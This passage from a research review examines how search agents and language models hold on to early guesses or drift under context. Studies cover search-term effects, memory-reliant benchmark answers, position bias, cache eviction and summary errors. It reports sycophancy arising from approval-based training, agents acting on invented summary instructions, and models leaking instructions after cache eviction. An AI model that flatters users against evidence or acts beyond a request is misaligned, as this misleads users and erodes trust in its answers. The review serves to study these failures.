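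Leung and Urminsky then assigned search terms at random, so that prior beliefs couldn't explain any difference. Some participants searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, in the direction of the assigned term. Other participants saw identical results under different search terms, and their beliefs did not differ, so the results had caused the change. Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 also moved people towards the view in the assigned query, even though they acknowledged the opposing view. In a laboratory version, 52% of students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

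One study measured how much people's choice of search terms affects their beliefs after a search. Of 751 participants, half used their own search term for caffeine and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards in the first group and a 0.55-point difference in the second. The broader term weakened the link between old and new beliefs, but most of it remained. Some of it should remain, since one page of results rarely justifies discarding everything a person knew before.

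Asking people to correct for their own searches had limited success. A second search made no detectable improvement, though that study had only 130 participants. In another study, people were asked before they searched how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

Changing the results was more effective. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that secretly replaced or supplemented the results for a participant's own search term. They also built two chatbots that answered the participant's question, one as relevantly as possible and the other with several perspectives.

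| Topic | What the broader version showed | Average belief, usual version | Average belief, broader version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and thinking ability | Search results for both views | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Health effects of caffeine | Own results alternating with results on benefits and risks | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Age and thinking ability | Chatbot answer with several perspectives | 3.40 | 3.98 |

Higher numbers mean a more positive view. In a fourth study, also about caffeine, people who saw broad results ended up with views between those of people who saw only benefits and people who saw only risks. In all four studies, participants rated the broader material as no less useful or relevant.

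People in these studies mostly accepted the other side's evidence once they saw it, so their main problem was failing to find it. But the studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also chose topics on which they expected people to be open to evidence. In the studies on age, they avoided mentioning President Biden, whose age was then a political issue, to keep partisan motives out. Broader search results may have less effect on the beliefs of people with a stake in the answer.

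### Searching for an answer or checking one

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, similarly argues that AI agents often guess an answer from memory and then use the web to check it. Its first test used existing benchmarks for search agents, including BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find. The researchers removed every search tool and gave each of six models four attempts per question, counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. Across four benchmarks, the models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, averaging 38.9%. High scores on these benchmarks therefore don't necessarily show that an agent is good at searching.

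The second test left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the right answer. The agents could find only irrelevant documents and documents that looked relevant but didn't help. These are the scores on BrowseComp questions, again with four attempts:

| Model | No search at all | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
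| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The paper considers this fall together with two results described earlier: more than half of the queries began in the model's own reasoning, and agents used supporting evidence less than a third of the time after finding it. It concludes that agents depend on what they already know and use search mainly as "a confirmation channel" for their own guesses. When search can't confirm a guess, they have no other way to reach an answer.

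The fall in scores is poor evidence of lock-in. An agent locked into its memories would have kept its answers when the search failed, and its score would have stayed near 26%. Instead, the failed search led these agents to give up correct answers.

The agents may even have been reasonable to give up their answers. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of an answer and expects a search to find support 90% of the time if the answer is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the answer is right fall from 1.5 to about 0.17, a probability of 14%. The agents could not have known that someone had removed the documents. An agent that is only 14% sure of an answer should still give it if it has nothing better and there is no penalty for guessing, but whether it does so depends on its instructions.

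Models without search were told to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain, whereas the default instructions for search agents called for rigorous research and told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". Some of the fall may therefore come from agents withholding a right answer they could still produce. This can't fully explain the fall, since the Kimi models used different search instructions and showed an equally sharp one. Allowing four attempts also favours the condition that encourages guessing, because four varied guesses are more likely to include the right answer.

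The paper suggests that misleading documents drew agents away from correct answers, but the scores alone don't show how many of the correct answers that were lost became refusals and how many became wrong answers. The difference matters because an agent that switches to a name from a misleading document has acquired a false belief, while one that refuses has become more cautious.

Knowing that a query came from the model's own reasoning also doesn't show why the model wrote it. The model could be trying to confirm an answer it already favours, but the query could equally be a good test of a guess or a sensible way to split up a complicated question. An agent's first query can't come from retrieved documents, because the agent hasn't retrieved any yet.

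The researchers then built a benchmark of 335 questions that models should not be able to answer from memory, because each depends on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without search, every model solved fewer than 2% of them. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Each model's score was about 14 to 36 percentage points lower than its BrowseComp score. People did about equally well on both, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of a BrowseComp sample.

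On BrowseComp, agents finished many questions after only a few steps. These short runs largely disappeared on the new benchmark, as one would expect if the agents had been quickly checking answers they already suspected. The paper therefore makes a good case that agents rely heavily on memory on older benchmarks. But checking a correct guess is an efficient way to search, so these results don't show whether false beliefs persist. Testing that would require questions on which a model confidently remembers the wrong answer but can still find documents supporting the right one.

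### When memory and documents disagree

Some evidence suggests that language models often accept what documents say too readily. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) cites ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark in which models could replace correct knowledge with incorrect retrieved text more than 60% of the time. The answers of such a model depend heavily on which documents it receives, so a one-sided query can do more damage than it would with a model that is less easily swayed by retrieved text.

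Agents also overlook correct answers that are available to them. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined how agents using live web search failed on 300 BrowseComp questions. They compared four ways of organizing an agent around OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since surpassed. They counted a run as showing confirmation bias if misleading early results led the agent to focus at least half of its queries on a wrong candidate. In one example, the right answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent was still searching for an actress from the Philippines at its 49th query.

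Only 6.7% to 9.7% of runs met this definition. In the two set-ups that answered the most questions correctly, the agent much more often came across the right answer during its search but didn't use it (26.0% and 30.7% of runs). The second of these set-ups answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, so it had come across the right answer in about 70% of its failures. The other two set-ups came across the right answer without using it in fewer than 2% of runs, probably because they rarely found it at all.

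An agent that retrieves the right answer but doesn't use it hasn't necessarily rejected counter-evidence. The right name may have appeared once among hundreds of search results, with nothing to connect it to the clues in the question. An agent can fail to recognize the answer in that case even if it holds no competing belief. The definition of confirmation bias is also strict enough that an agent could spend a third of its budget on a wrong candidate, run out of searches, and still not meet the definition.

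Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, found further signs of unused evidence in six deep-research systems, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. They sorted the retrieved text into clusters, ranked the clusters by relevance to the user's question, and checked which ones the system had used. Each ignored cluster received a penalty:

penalty = size × number of less relevant clusters used / rank

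The most relevant cluster has rank 1, so a system does badly if it skips large, highly relevant clusters and uses less relevant ones. The researchers divided the total penalty by the worst possible total to get a score from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst. Salesforce's system scored 0.10, OpenAI's 0.31 and xAI's Grok 0.48. The researchers picked the 100 test questions because they tended to produce errors, so the scores probably overstate the problem in ordinary use.

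They also looked for actions based on the system's earlier fabrications. In the five systems where they could measure this, such actions made up 0.2% to 1.8% of the total. Even one could send a long run in the wrong direction, but they are too rare to explain most wrong steps. The count also leaves out steps that follow from a plausible but mistaken guess, such as searching for more database faults. Those steps are closer to the subject of this report.

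### One-sided answers and early choices

DeepTRACE is an audit of commercial search and research tools as of August 2025. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gave them 168 debate questions, many of which presuppose an answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted a response as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against the position in the question. GPT-5's deep-research mode was one-sided 54.7% of the time, Perplexity's 63.1%, Gemini's 80.1% and Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" 94.8%. You.com's ARI, which listed about 199 sources per answer, gave no one-sided answers.

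Deep research made some tools more cautious but did not make their answers balanced. In Perplexity's ordinary search, 81.6% of answers were both one-sided and highly confident. In its deep-research mode, that share fell to 5.6%, though most answers still covered only one side.

A "why" question asks for reasons on one side, so a one-sided reply may be a direct answer to it. Because the audit measured finished answers, we can't tell from it whether a tool failed to find the opposing evidence or found it and left it out. GPT-5's deep-research mode sometimes argued for opposite sides of the same debate, depending on which side the question favoured, so a fixed belief can't explain those answers. The tool was following the user's wording, perhaps out of sycophancy or because it took the question literally.

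Chance differences early in a run can also affect its conclusion. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer 20 questions ten times each. They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, in one part of one step and kept the rest as predictable as possible. Each cell in the table gives the chance that two runs on the same question ended with different answers, first at a moderate temperature and then at a high one.

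| Source of randomness | First step | Third step |
|---|---|---|
| Writing queries | 37%, 51% | 36%, 34% |
| Summarizing results | 58%, 53% | 28%, 30% |
| Reasoning about the evidence | 59%, 62% | 32%, 41% |

Randomness in the first step generally mattered more than randomness in the third. This was due more to how the agent summarized and interpreted its first results than to its first query. At the moderate temperature, it made almost no difference whether the random query came first or third. The runs cited fairly similar sources but differed much more in the findings they reported.

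When two runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so the later steps often failed to correct an error that an early difference had set off. This would be expected if first impressions steer later reading, as in Rabin and Schrag's model, but random variation isn't in itself a bias towards an existing belief. The experiment also used only one fairly small model.

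Zhai and colleagues reduced the variation between runs by making the agent write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format and by keeping only the early queries that several attempts agreed on. On 20 harder questions, the chance that two runs disagreed fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. But relying on agreement is risky when the model has a strong false belief, because every attempt may start with the same misleading query.

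## Studies of long contexts, stored memory and early commitment

Zhai and colleagues found that an agent's first few steps can decide its final answer. On a long run, early material can gain an advantage in three more ways. The model may use text at the start of its context window better than text in the middle. When the history gets too long, a deletion rule or a summary may keep whatever looked important earlier. And the agent's own early statements stay in the history, where it later reads them alongside the evidence.

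### Where a document sits in the context

To produce each new token, a language model compares a "query" with a "key" for every earlier token and turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Because the total is fixed, irrelevant tokens take weight away from relevant ones, which *Make Each Token Count* (2026) calls attention dilution. If one relevant token scores 5 points higher than each irrelevant one, it gets e⁵ (about 148) times as much weight. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens it gets 13% of the attention, but among 100,000 it gets only 0.15%. Real models run many of these calculations in parallel, so they handle irrelevant tokens better than this example suggests.

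The position of information in the context also affects how well models use it. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last, and the researchers described information in between as "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reviews two likely causes. The earliest tokens attract attention whatever they contain, and a common way of encoding position favours recent tokens. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its title with the 2023 paper, traces the pattern to training. Models trained to recall distant text came to favour the start, those trained to recall recent text came to favour the end, and those trained on both did worst in the middle.

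The effect is now much smaller. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 percentage points when the right document was in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test with 20 documents in four languages. The average gap between the best and worst positions was 2.2 points for GPT-5.2, 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 8.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Most models still did slightly worse when the document was in the middle. Thinking mode made the results more even, and it did more than help models find the document. Of the 65 questions on which thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2, 38% were ones where the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents without it.

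Twenty documents fill only a small part of a million-token window, and Li and colleagues picked the 19 irrelevant ones at random. The gap could be larger on a long run full of similar material. But position effects don't depend on the model's beliefs. They help preserve a first guess only if the first searches reflected that guess and the counter-evidence appeared in the middle of the context. Counter-evidence that has just arrived is at the end, one of the positions where models use information best.

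### Deleting what has drawn little attention

A key-value cache stores each token's key and its "value", which holds what the token contributes. The cache grows with the context and uses a lot of memory, so some systems delete, or "evict", part of it. *H2O* (2023) introduced a rule that keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, plus the most recent ones. *BellowsKV* (2026) describes two alternatives. SnapKV scores tokens by the attention they get from the latest queries, and StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Under any of these rules, later queries cannot use a deleted token.

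H2O's rule looks likely to cause lock-in. Suppose the online shop's agent has spent an hour on its database theory. It has given a lot of attention to the database log lines and little to the line about the payment library, so the software deletes the library line. The agent can then never attend to that line again, even if it later starts to doubt the database theory.

Early attention is a poor guide to which tokens will matter later. *LazyEviction* (2025) tracked tokens through long reasoning tasks and found that those critical in later steps were often outside the top half for attention in earlier ones. *AvoKV-E* (2026) tested 892 cached tokens from a model's solutions to five mathematics problems by deleting each one separately and measuring how much the model's next eight predictions changed. Deleting high-attention tokens disrupted the predictions, as expected, but so did deleting one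 group of low-attention tokens. *AvoKV-E* argues that a rule based only on attention conflates "not yet read" with "not useful".

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing one-sided deletion. It tested five eviction methods, including H2O, on two fairly small models. Each model received one instruction to carry out a task and another not to reveal its instructions. When the secrecy instruction came first, most methods deleted more of it than of the task instruction, and the models leaked their instructions while still doing the task well. When the task instruction came first, task performance fell quickly instead. The later instruction usually fared better, so these methods did not simply favour what came first.

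These experiments used instructions and mathematics, and none of them measured whether eviction removes counter-evidence more often than supporting evidence. An experimenter could test this by leading a model towards one hypothesis, showing it equal numbers of passages for and against, and comparing how much of each the model keeps. It might keep more of the counter-evidence, because a surprising passage may draw more attention than a familiar one. Eviction can also help. In *Make Each Token Count*, a model that had learned what to evict got the best results on long contexts, ahead of one that kept everything.

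### What summaries and memories keep

Compaction shortens the text itself, so two different histories can produce the same summary, as *KVMem* (2026) points out. For example, the logs might mention Tuesday's library update in one history but not in the other. If compaction reduces both to "database timeouts found; next, add capacity", the agent can't tell from the summary whether the logs mentioned the update.

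The prompts used to write summaries favour the current plan. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under this prompt, a summary should include progress, key decisions, constraints, critical data and next steps, but need not include evidence against the decisions or rejected alternatives. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summary prompts, 21 of which called for decisions or next steps.

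Min and Chen then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working on simulated phone and email tasks. They used another model to check whether each entry could be traced to either the previous summary or something the environment had returned. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers could not, compared with 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of open to-do items. These figures are upper limits because the checking model was strict. An untraced to-do item may still be right, since a plan always goes beyond what the environment has returned. The danger is that the agent can't tell the summarizer's guesses from established facts.

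In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that led to the failure carried out a summary entry. Twenty-two of those entries had no support in the earlier outputs, and three contradicted them. Successful runs may also have followed unsupported entries, so these counts don't prove that the entries caused the failures. Stronger evidence is that deleting them raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9% across two benchmarks and two models.

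However, early errors usually didn't persist from one summary to the next. Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the following summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Each new summary contained about four such items, most of them new. The errors seem to come more from repeated invention than from one false belief persisting through a long run.

Stored memory carries a more direct risk of lock-in, because an entry can outlast the evidence behind it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested systems that extract facts from conversations and save them. One system turned rumours such as "rumor has it X was promoted" into flat statements in 11 of 12 cases, though it never did this to statements containing "probably". An agent that relies on such an entry can update correctly on the altered evidence and still become overconfident. Suppose a rumour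 warrants a likelihood ratio of 2 and an official record a ratio of 20. An agent that starts at even odds should end at 67% after the rumour, but it will end at 95% if its memory has stored the rumour as an official record.

*Belief Memory* (2026) describes how such an entry could go uncorrected. If an agent stores "API X failed", it becomes less likely to try that service again and so less likely to discover that the service now works. The cold-medicine patient made the same mistake. The paper recommends storing several possibilities with their probabilities. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports that once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memories did worse than agents with no memory, and that removing contradicted entries kept accuracy up.

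The same review reports that summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints in one test. On a set of software tasks, replacing old tool results with placeholders, without rewriting anything, worked as well as summarizing and used fewer resources. These studies show that summaries lose information, but none of them compares how much supporting and opposing evidence a summary keeps, so they don't show whether the loss favors the agent's current belief.

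### The agent's own statements as evidence

A language model reads its earlier answers as part of its context, much as it reads search results. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers in models' conversation histories, attributed to either the user or the model. Performance fell by 10% to 62%, depending on the model, and fell further as the number of turns with wrong answers grew. The models also became more confident. The researchers drew the wrong answers at random from multiple-choice options, so the models were adopting answers they might never have chosen themselves.

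Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that carry out household tasks in text-based simulations. In a typical failure, the agent sees a knife on the counter and then writes that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three points. They scored each answer as

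belief = (yes − no, given the history) − (yes − no, given no history)

where "yes" and "no" are the model's raw scores for those two words. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general tendency to say yes to that question.

Before acting, the agents had no strong belief either way. After choosing an action, but before seeing its result, they had a strong, wrong belief about the outcome. Seeing the result changed this belief only slightly, and on average it stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a plain description of the true situation to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and their success rate rose markedly, so the agents were able to complete these tasks. The researchers selected cases in which the agent had ignored something, so the experiment shows what happens in such failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

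Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, requires the agent to write down the expected result of its last action, whether the observation matches, and a revised description of the situation before it acts again. The model writes the expectation after it has received the observation, so this isn't a true forecast, but the comparison makes a mismatch harder to miss. Success rates rose by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers only changed a large model's prompts, and by 10.4 points when they trained small models to use the method. On one set of tasks, the method raised the large model's success rate from 47.6% to 49.8%, while telling the model to reflect repeatedly gave 46.3% and used more tokens.

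The revised description also replaces the full history. On one of the small models, this cut the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shorter context rather than better handling of surprises.

### Early notes in a simulated medical record

Agents can also adopt one another's early judgements. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play several doctors who see the same simulated child and write in a shared medical record. The child suddenly develops obsessive behaviour after an infection, and doctors disagree about whether infections can trigger such symptoms. The researchers asked each agent for its view after every visit.

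Moore and colleagues tried six orders of specialists, each with 16 visits and run three times, and scored the agents' belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10. The paediatrician's belief rose most when the child had seen a rheumatologist early, and the rheumatologist's belief was stronger if the child had already seen a neurologist rather than a psychiatrist. They also report that early notes strongly influenced later reasoning even when later evidence contradicted them, and that hiding those notes weakened the effect, but they give no figure for either finding. Agents revised their beliefs most reliably when they were forced to address a contradiction, for example by a parent's question or an instruction to reconcile conflicting findings.

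The order of visits also changed which tests the doctors requested, so later doctors sometimes saw different evidence. The researchers had also given the agents stubborn roles. The paediatrician's instructions, for example, described a cautious doctor and listed research against the infection theory. This agent's stated belief depended on how it was questioned. It was still "skeptical" at the tenth visit when asked to choose a position, but when asked to list likely diagnoses first, it named an infection-related syndrome by the second visit, from the same clinical information. Its stated skepticism may therefore have been partly role-play.

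### Withdrawing an early commitment

In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) describe a system meant to stop a research agent from building on a conclusion too soon. They added it to an existing agent, Open Deep Research. The system keeps a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and draft passages, with links showing which of these support, contradict or depend on others. If the shop's agent accepts the database theory, the graph links that commitment to the plan to add capacity and to the paragraph where the agent blames the database.

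Before the agent accepts a claim, the system estimates how hard it would be to reverse:

risk = (narrowing + contradiction + repair) / 3 × (1 − coverage)

Narrowing measures how much the commitment would reduce uncertainty between the hypotheses. Contradiction is the share of the weighted evidence that opposes the claim. Repair reflects the amount of later work that would depend on the claim. Coverage is the estimated chance that planned research would expose a mistake. All four range from 0 to 1, and the system blocks the commitment if the risk is above 0.35.

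Suppose the first three values for the database theory are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.6. If the planned searches have a 50% chance of exposing an error, the risk is 0.3 and the agent may commit to the theory. If the searches all concern the database and the chance is only 20%, the risk is 0.48 and the agent has to keep considering other theories.

The system keeps checking claims after accepting them. If it finds strong, reliable counter-evidence and a claim's estimated probability falls below 50%, it withdraws the commitment and any justification that served only that commitment. It marks dependent plans and draft passages as out of date but keeps findings that have independent support. The agent doesn't have to start again, and the withdrawal requires no more language model calls.

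Abaskohi and colleagues tested four models on two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each. On average, the share of expected findings that appeared in the reports rose by 3.6 points. With GPT-4o, the share of accepted commitments that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. When the researchers made the agent start from the least plausible of five hypotheses, that share fell from 46.4% to 20.2%.

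Tests of the separate parts suggest that blocking commitments helps more than withdrawing them. On one benchmark, the original GPT-4o agent reported 16.2% of the expected findings. Withdrawal alone raised this to 17.8%, blocking alone to 19.0%, and both together to 19.6%.

The measure of overturned commitments counts a commitment as premature only if the agent later collects evidence against it. An agent that accepts the database theory and never looks at anything else would therefore get a perfect score, although it is the clearest case of lock-in. The rise in reported findings is better evidence that the method helps. The researchers didn't check the accuracy of the risk estimates, which come partly from GPT-4o's predictions.

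### Beliefs that move as the context grows

Other studies find that models' beliefs change easily. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task that filled the context window, and asked again. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides of safety questions and moral dilemmas. In the persuasion task, one model tried to convince the other over ten rounds. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered survey questions on politics. In the research task, it searched the web for material on the same subjects. The table shows the share of stated views that changed.

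| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Geng and colleagues found that views changed less after research than after reading. They attribute this to the research agent saving short excerpts and summaries instead of long texts, so a relevance filter may have kept the original views in place. When the texts were conservative, views generally shifted more with longer reading. When they were progressive, views tended to change early or not at all.

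The cause of the shifts is unclear. When the researchers masked the sentences most closely related to each survey question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. In one test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, and it still changed 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. The general tone of a text may matter more than its arguments. But the survey questions were about values and policy, so a changed answer isn't necessarily an error, and a model that never changed its answers after ten rounds of good arguments would be entrenched.

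In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tested how well seven older models track a user's beliefs over many sessions, rather than how the models' own beliefs change. They built 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each and asked the models to estimate what the user believed at each point. In some sessions the user changed their mind after meeting new evidence, and in others the conversation pushed for a change without any evidence. Giving models the five most relevant earlier sessions raised their average score for following real changes by 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but raised their score for resisting unsupported changes by only 0.02.

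Myakala and colleagues conclude that models trade off stability against adaptability. GPT-4o, with access to earlier sessions, scored highest on adapting to real changes (0.83) but only 0.61 on resisting false ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Among the other six models, however, those that did better on one score mostly did better on the other. The resistance score is also doubtful. It compares the direction in which the model's estimate moved with that of the user's belief, in sessions where the user's belief should hardly have changed. If the user's belief doesn't change, any model gets a perfect score, however far its own estimate moves.

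### Why beliefs drift in some studies and stick in others

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different starting points. Geng and colleagues measured change from the view a model held before it read anything, while Wang and colleagues measured how much an agent resisted changing a belief it had formed during the task. An agent can drift away from what it believed before a run and then stick to what it came to believe early in that run. The paediatrician in *Ask WhAI* moved towards the infection theory over 16 visits, but early notes still influenced how its view changed.

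The two cases also differ in how much text supports each side. In the persuasion experiment, a model faced ten rounds of argument against its view. The household agent had a single line of counter-evidence and a history full of its own plans. Models could move away from their view in the first case and keep it in the second because they follow whatever dominates the context. That would also explain why wrong answers in the history have more effect as they accumulate, but nobody has tested it by varying the amount of text on each side of the same question.

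Whether wrong advice does more harm early or late can depend on how it is presented. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) gave models bad advice on questions they had first answered correctly. A note that only recommended the wrong answer did more harm when the model read it late, but a note with a false explanation did more harm when the model read it early. Perhaps the model builds on an explanation, whereas a bare recommendation influences it mainly by being recent.

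A long history could cause errors through its length or its content. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates the two by measuring accuracy at the same late turn of a long task while varying how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy fell with length even when the earlier answers were all correct, and it fell further when more of them were wrong. Larger models lost less accuracy as length increased but were no less affected by their own past mistakes. Xiao and Yu's comparison of dead-end and neutral records of nearly equal length also points to content as a cause of errors.

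Thinking mode removed the effect of past mistakes in the Qwen3 models that the paper tested. At turn 100, their accuracy stayed about the same however many errors the history contained. A model that works out each answer afresh has less need to rely on its previous ones, at least when the task gives it all the information it needs. But it can't recover information that a summary has dropped. GPT-5.6 Luna is also a reasoning model, and in most of the failures that Min and Chen traced, it followed the instructions in its summary.

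## Experiments on sycophancy and reward as motives

An agent that follows a bad summary or repeats its own wrong answer may gain nothing by it. Experiments on sycophancy and on rewards in training test more directly whether incentives have an effect.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model to write answers the reward model scores highly. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed such comparisons from Anthropic. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to score well sometimes made it less truthful and more likely to agree with the user.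 In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, people choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Training usually also penalizes the language model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is:

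new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise about 7.4 times, so a model that used to agree with a mistaken user 20% of the time would now do so 65% of the time. The preference term in Hyland and Albarracin's formula has the same form, so a model trained this way can behave as if it valued agreement for its own sake, even if agreeing is only a habit.

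According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), this amplification requires that answers endorsing the user's view already tend to earn high rewards, so that the reward model learns agreement as a feature of good answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training so that agreement can't increase, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced.

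### Three reasons to adopt a user's belief

Researchers often measure sycophancy by adding a user's opinion to a question and counting how many answers change. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews a study in which a simple statement of belief led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time, averaged over seven model families.

Such a figure mixes different reasons for agreeing. If the engineer on duty at the online shop blames the database, an agent might agree because it treats that opinion as evidence, which can be reasonable, or because its training rewarded agreement. It might also search for database faults, find some, and become convinced by the results, as some of Xiao and Yu's agents seem to have done when the user suggested a wrong answer.

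Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the use of an opinion as evidence from a special deference to the user. The method asks a model for its prior belief in a theory and for the chance of some evidence if the theory is true or false, then uses Bayes' rule to work out what the model should believe after seeing that evidence. For the report on the spare database, the answer was 33%. The method then asks for the model's actual belief, using three versions of the prompt:

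| Version of the prompt | Model's belief in the database theory | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 33% | 1/2 |
| "Maria believes it's the database" | 40% | 2/3 |
| "I believe it's the database" | 57% | 4/3 |

In this invented example, Maria's opinion multiplies the odds by 4/3, and the odds then double when the same opinion comes from the user instead. Atwell and colleagues report the natural logarithms of these factors, which here are 0.29 and 0.69. A test that compared only the first and last versions would count the whole change, 0.98, as sycophancy.

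They tested fairly small or old models on three kinds of question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was acceptable in a given culture. These are the average changes in log odds:

| Model | Effect of a named person's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
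| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra effect of an opinion coming from the user was statistically significant for every model, but its size varied greatly. It would move a 50% belief to 76% in the smallest Llama model and to just under 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the total shift occurred regardless of whose opinion it was.

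Even the extra effect doesn't prove that the model is seeking approval. These prompts identify the third party only by a common first name, so a model might reasonably assume that the user knows more about the situation. An experimenter could rule this out by telling the model that both people have the same information. The third-party version may also elicit some sycophancy, since a user who mentions only one opinion may seem to share it.

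Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each belief was from the Bayesian answer, which is 33% in the example. That answer leaves out the user's opinion, so the measure counts even a sensible response to a well-informed engineer as an error. Sycophancy sometimes reduced the error by accident. For example, a model that gave the database theory a 20% probability would get closer to 33% by leaning towards a user who believed it.

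One attempted remedy was to train the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent estimates. This cut the extra effect of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, but raised the effect of a named person's opinion from −0.04 to 0.66. The model had mostly stopped favouring the user by giving more weight to other people's opinions.

BASIL gives the model its evidence directly, so it can't detect bias in how an agent searches. An experiment could test for this by having an agent search with and without the user's opinion, then giving each set of documents separately to a fresh model that never sees the opinion. If the fresh model's answers differ, the search has introduced a bias that affects the answers without any further sycophancy.

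### Changing the reward

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, changed what a model was rewarded for and then examined its reasoning. They trained five versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. One was rewarded for complying with harmful requests. Two chose between a safe option and a risky one, with one version rewarded for recommending the safe option and the other for recommending the risky one. The last two chose between an immediate payoff and a larger, delayed one, again with opposite rewards. The last four versions were scored only on their recommendations and correct formatting, so they gained nothing directly from making any particular argument.

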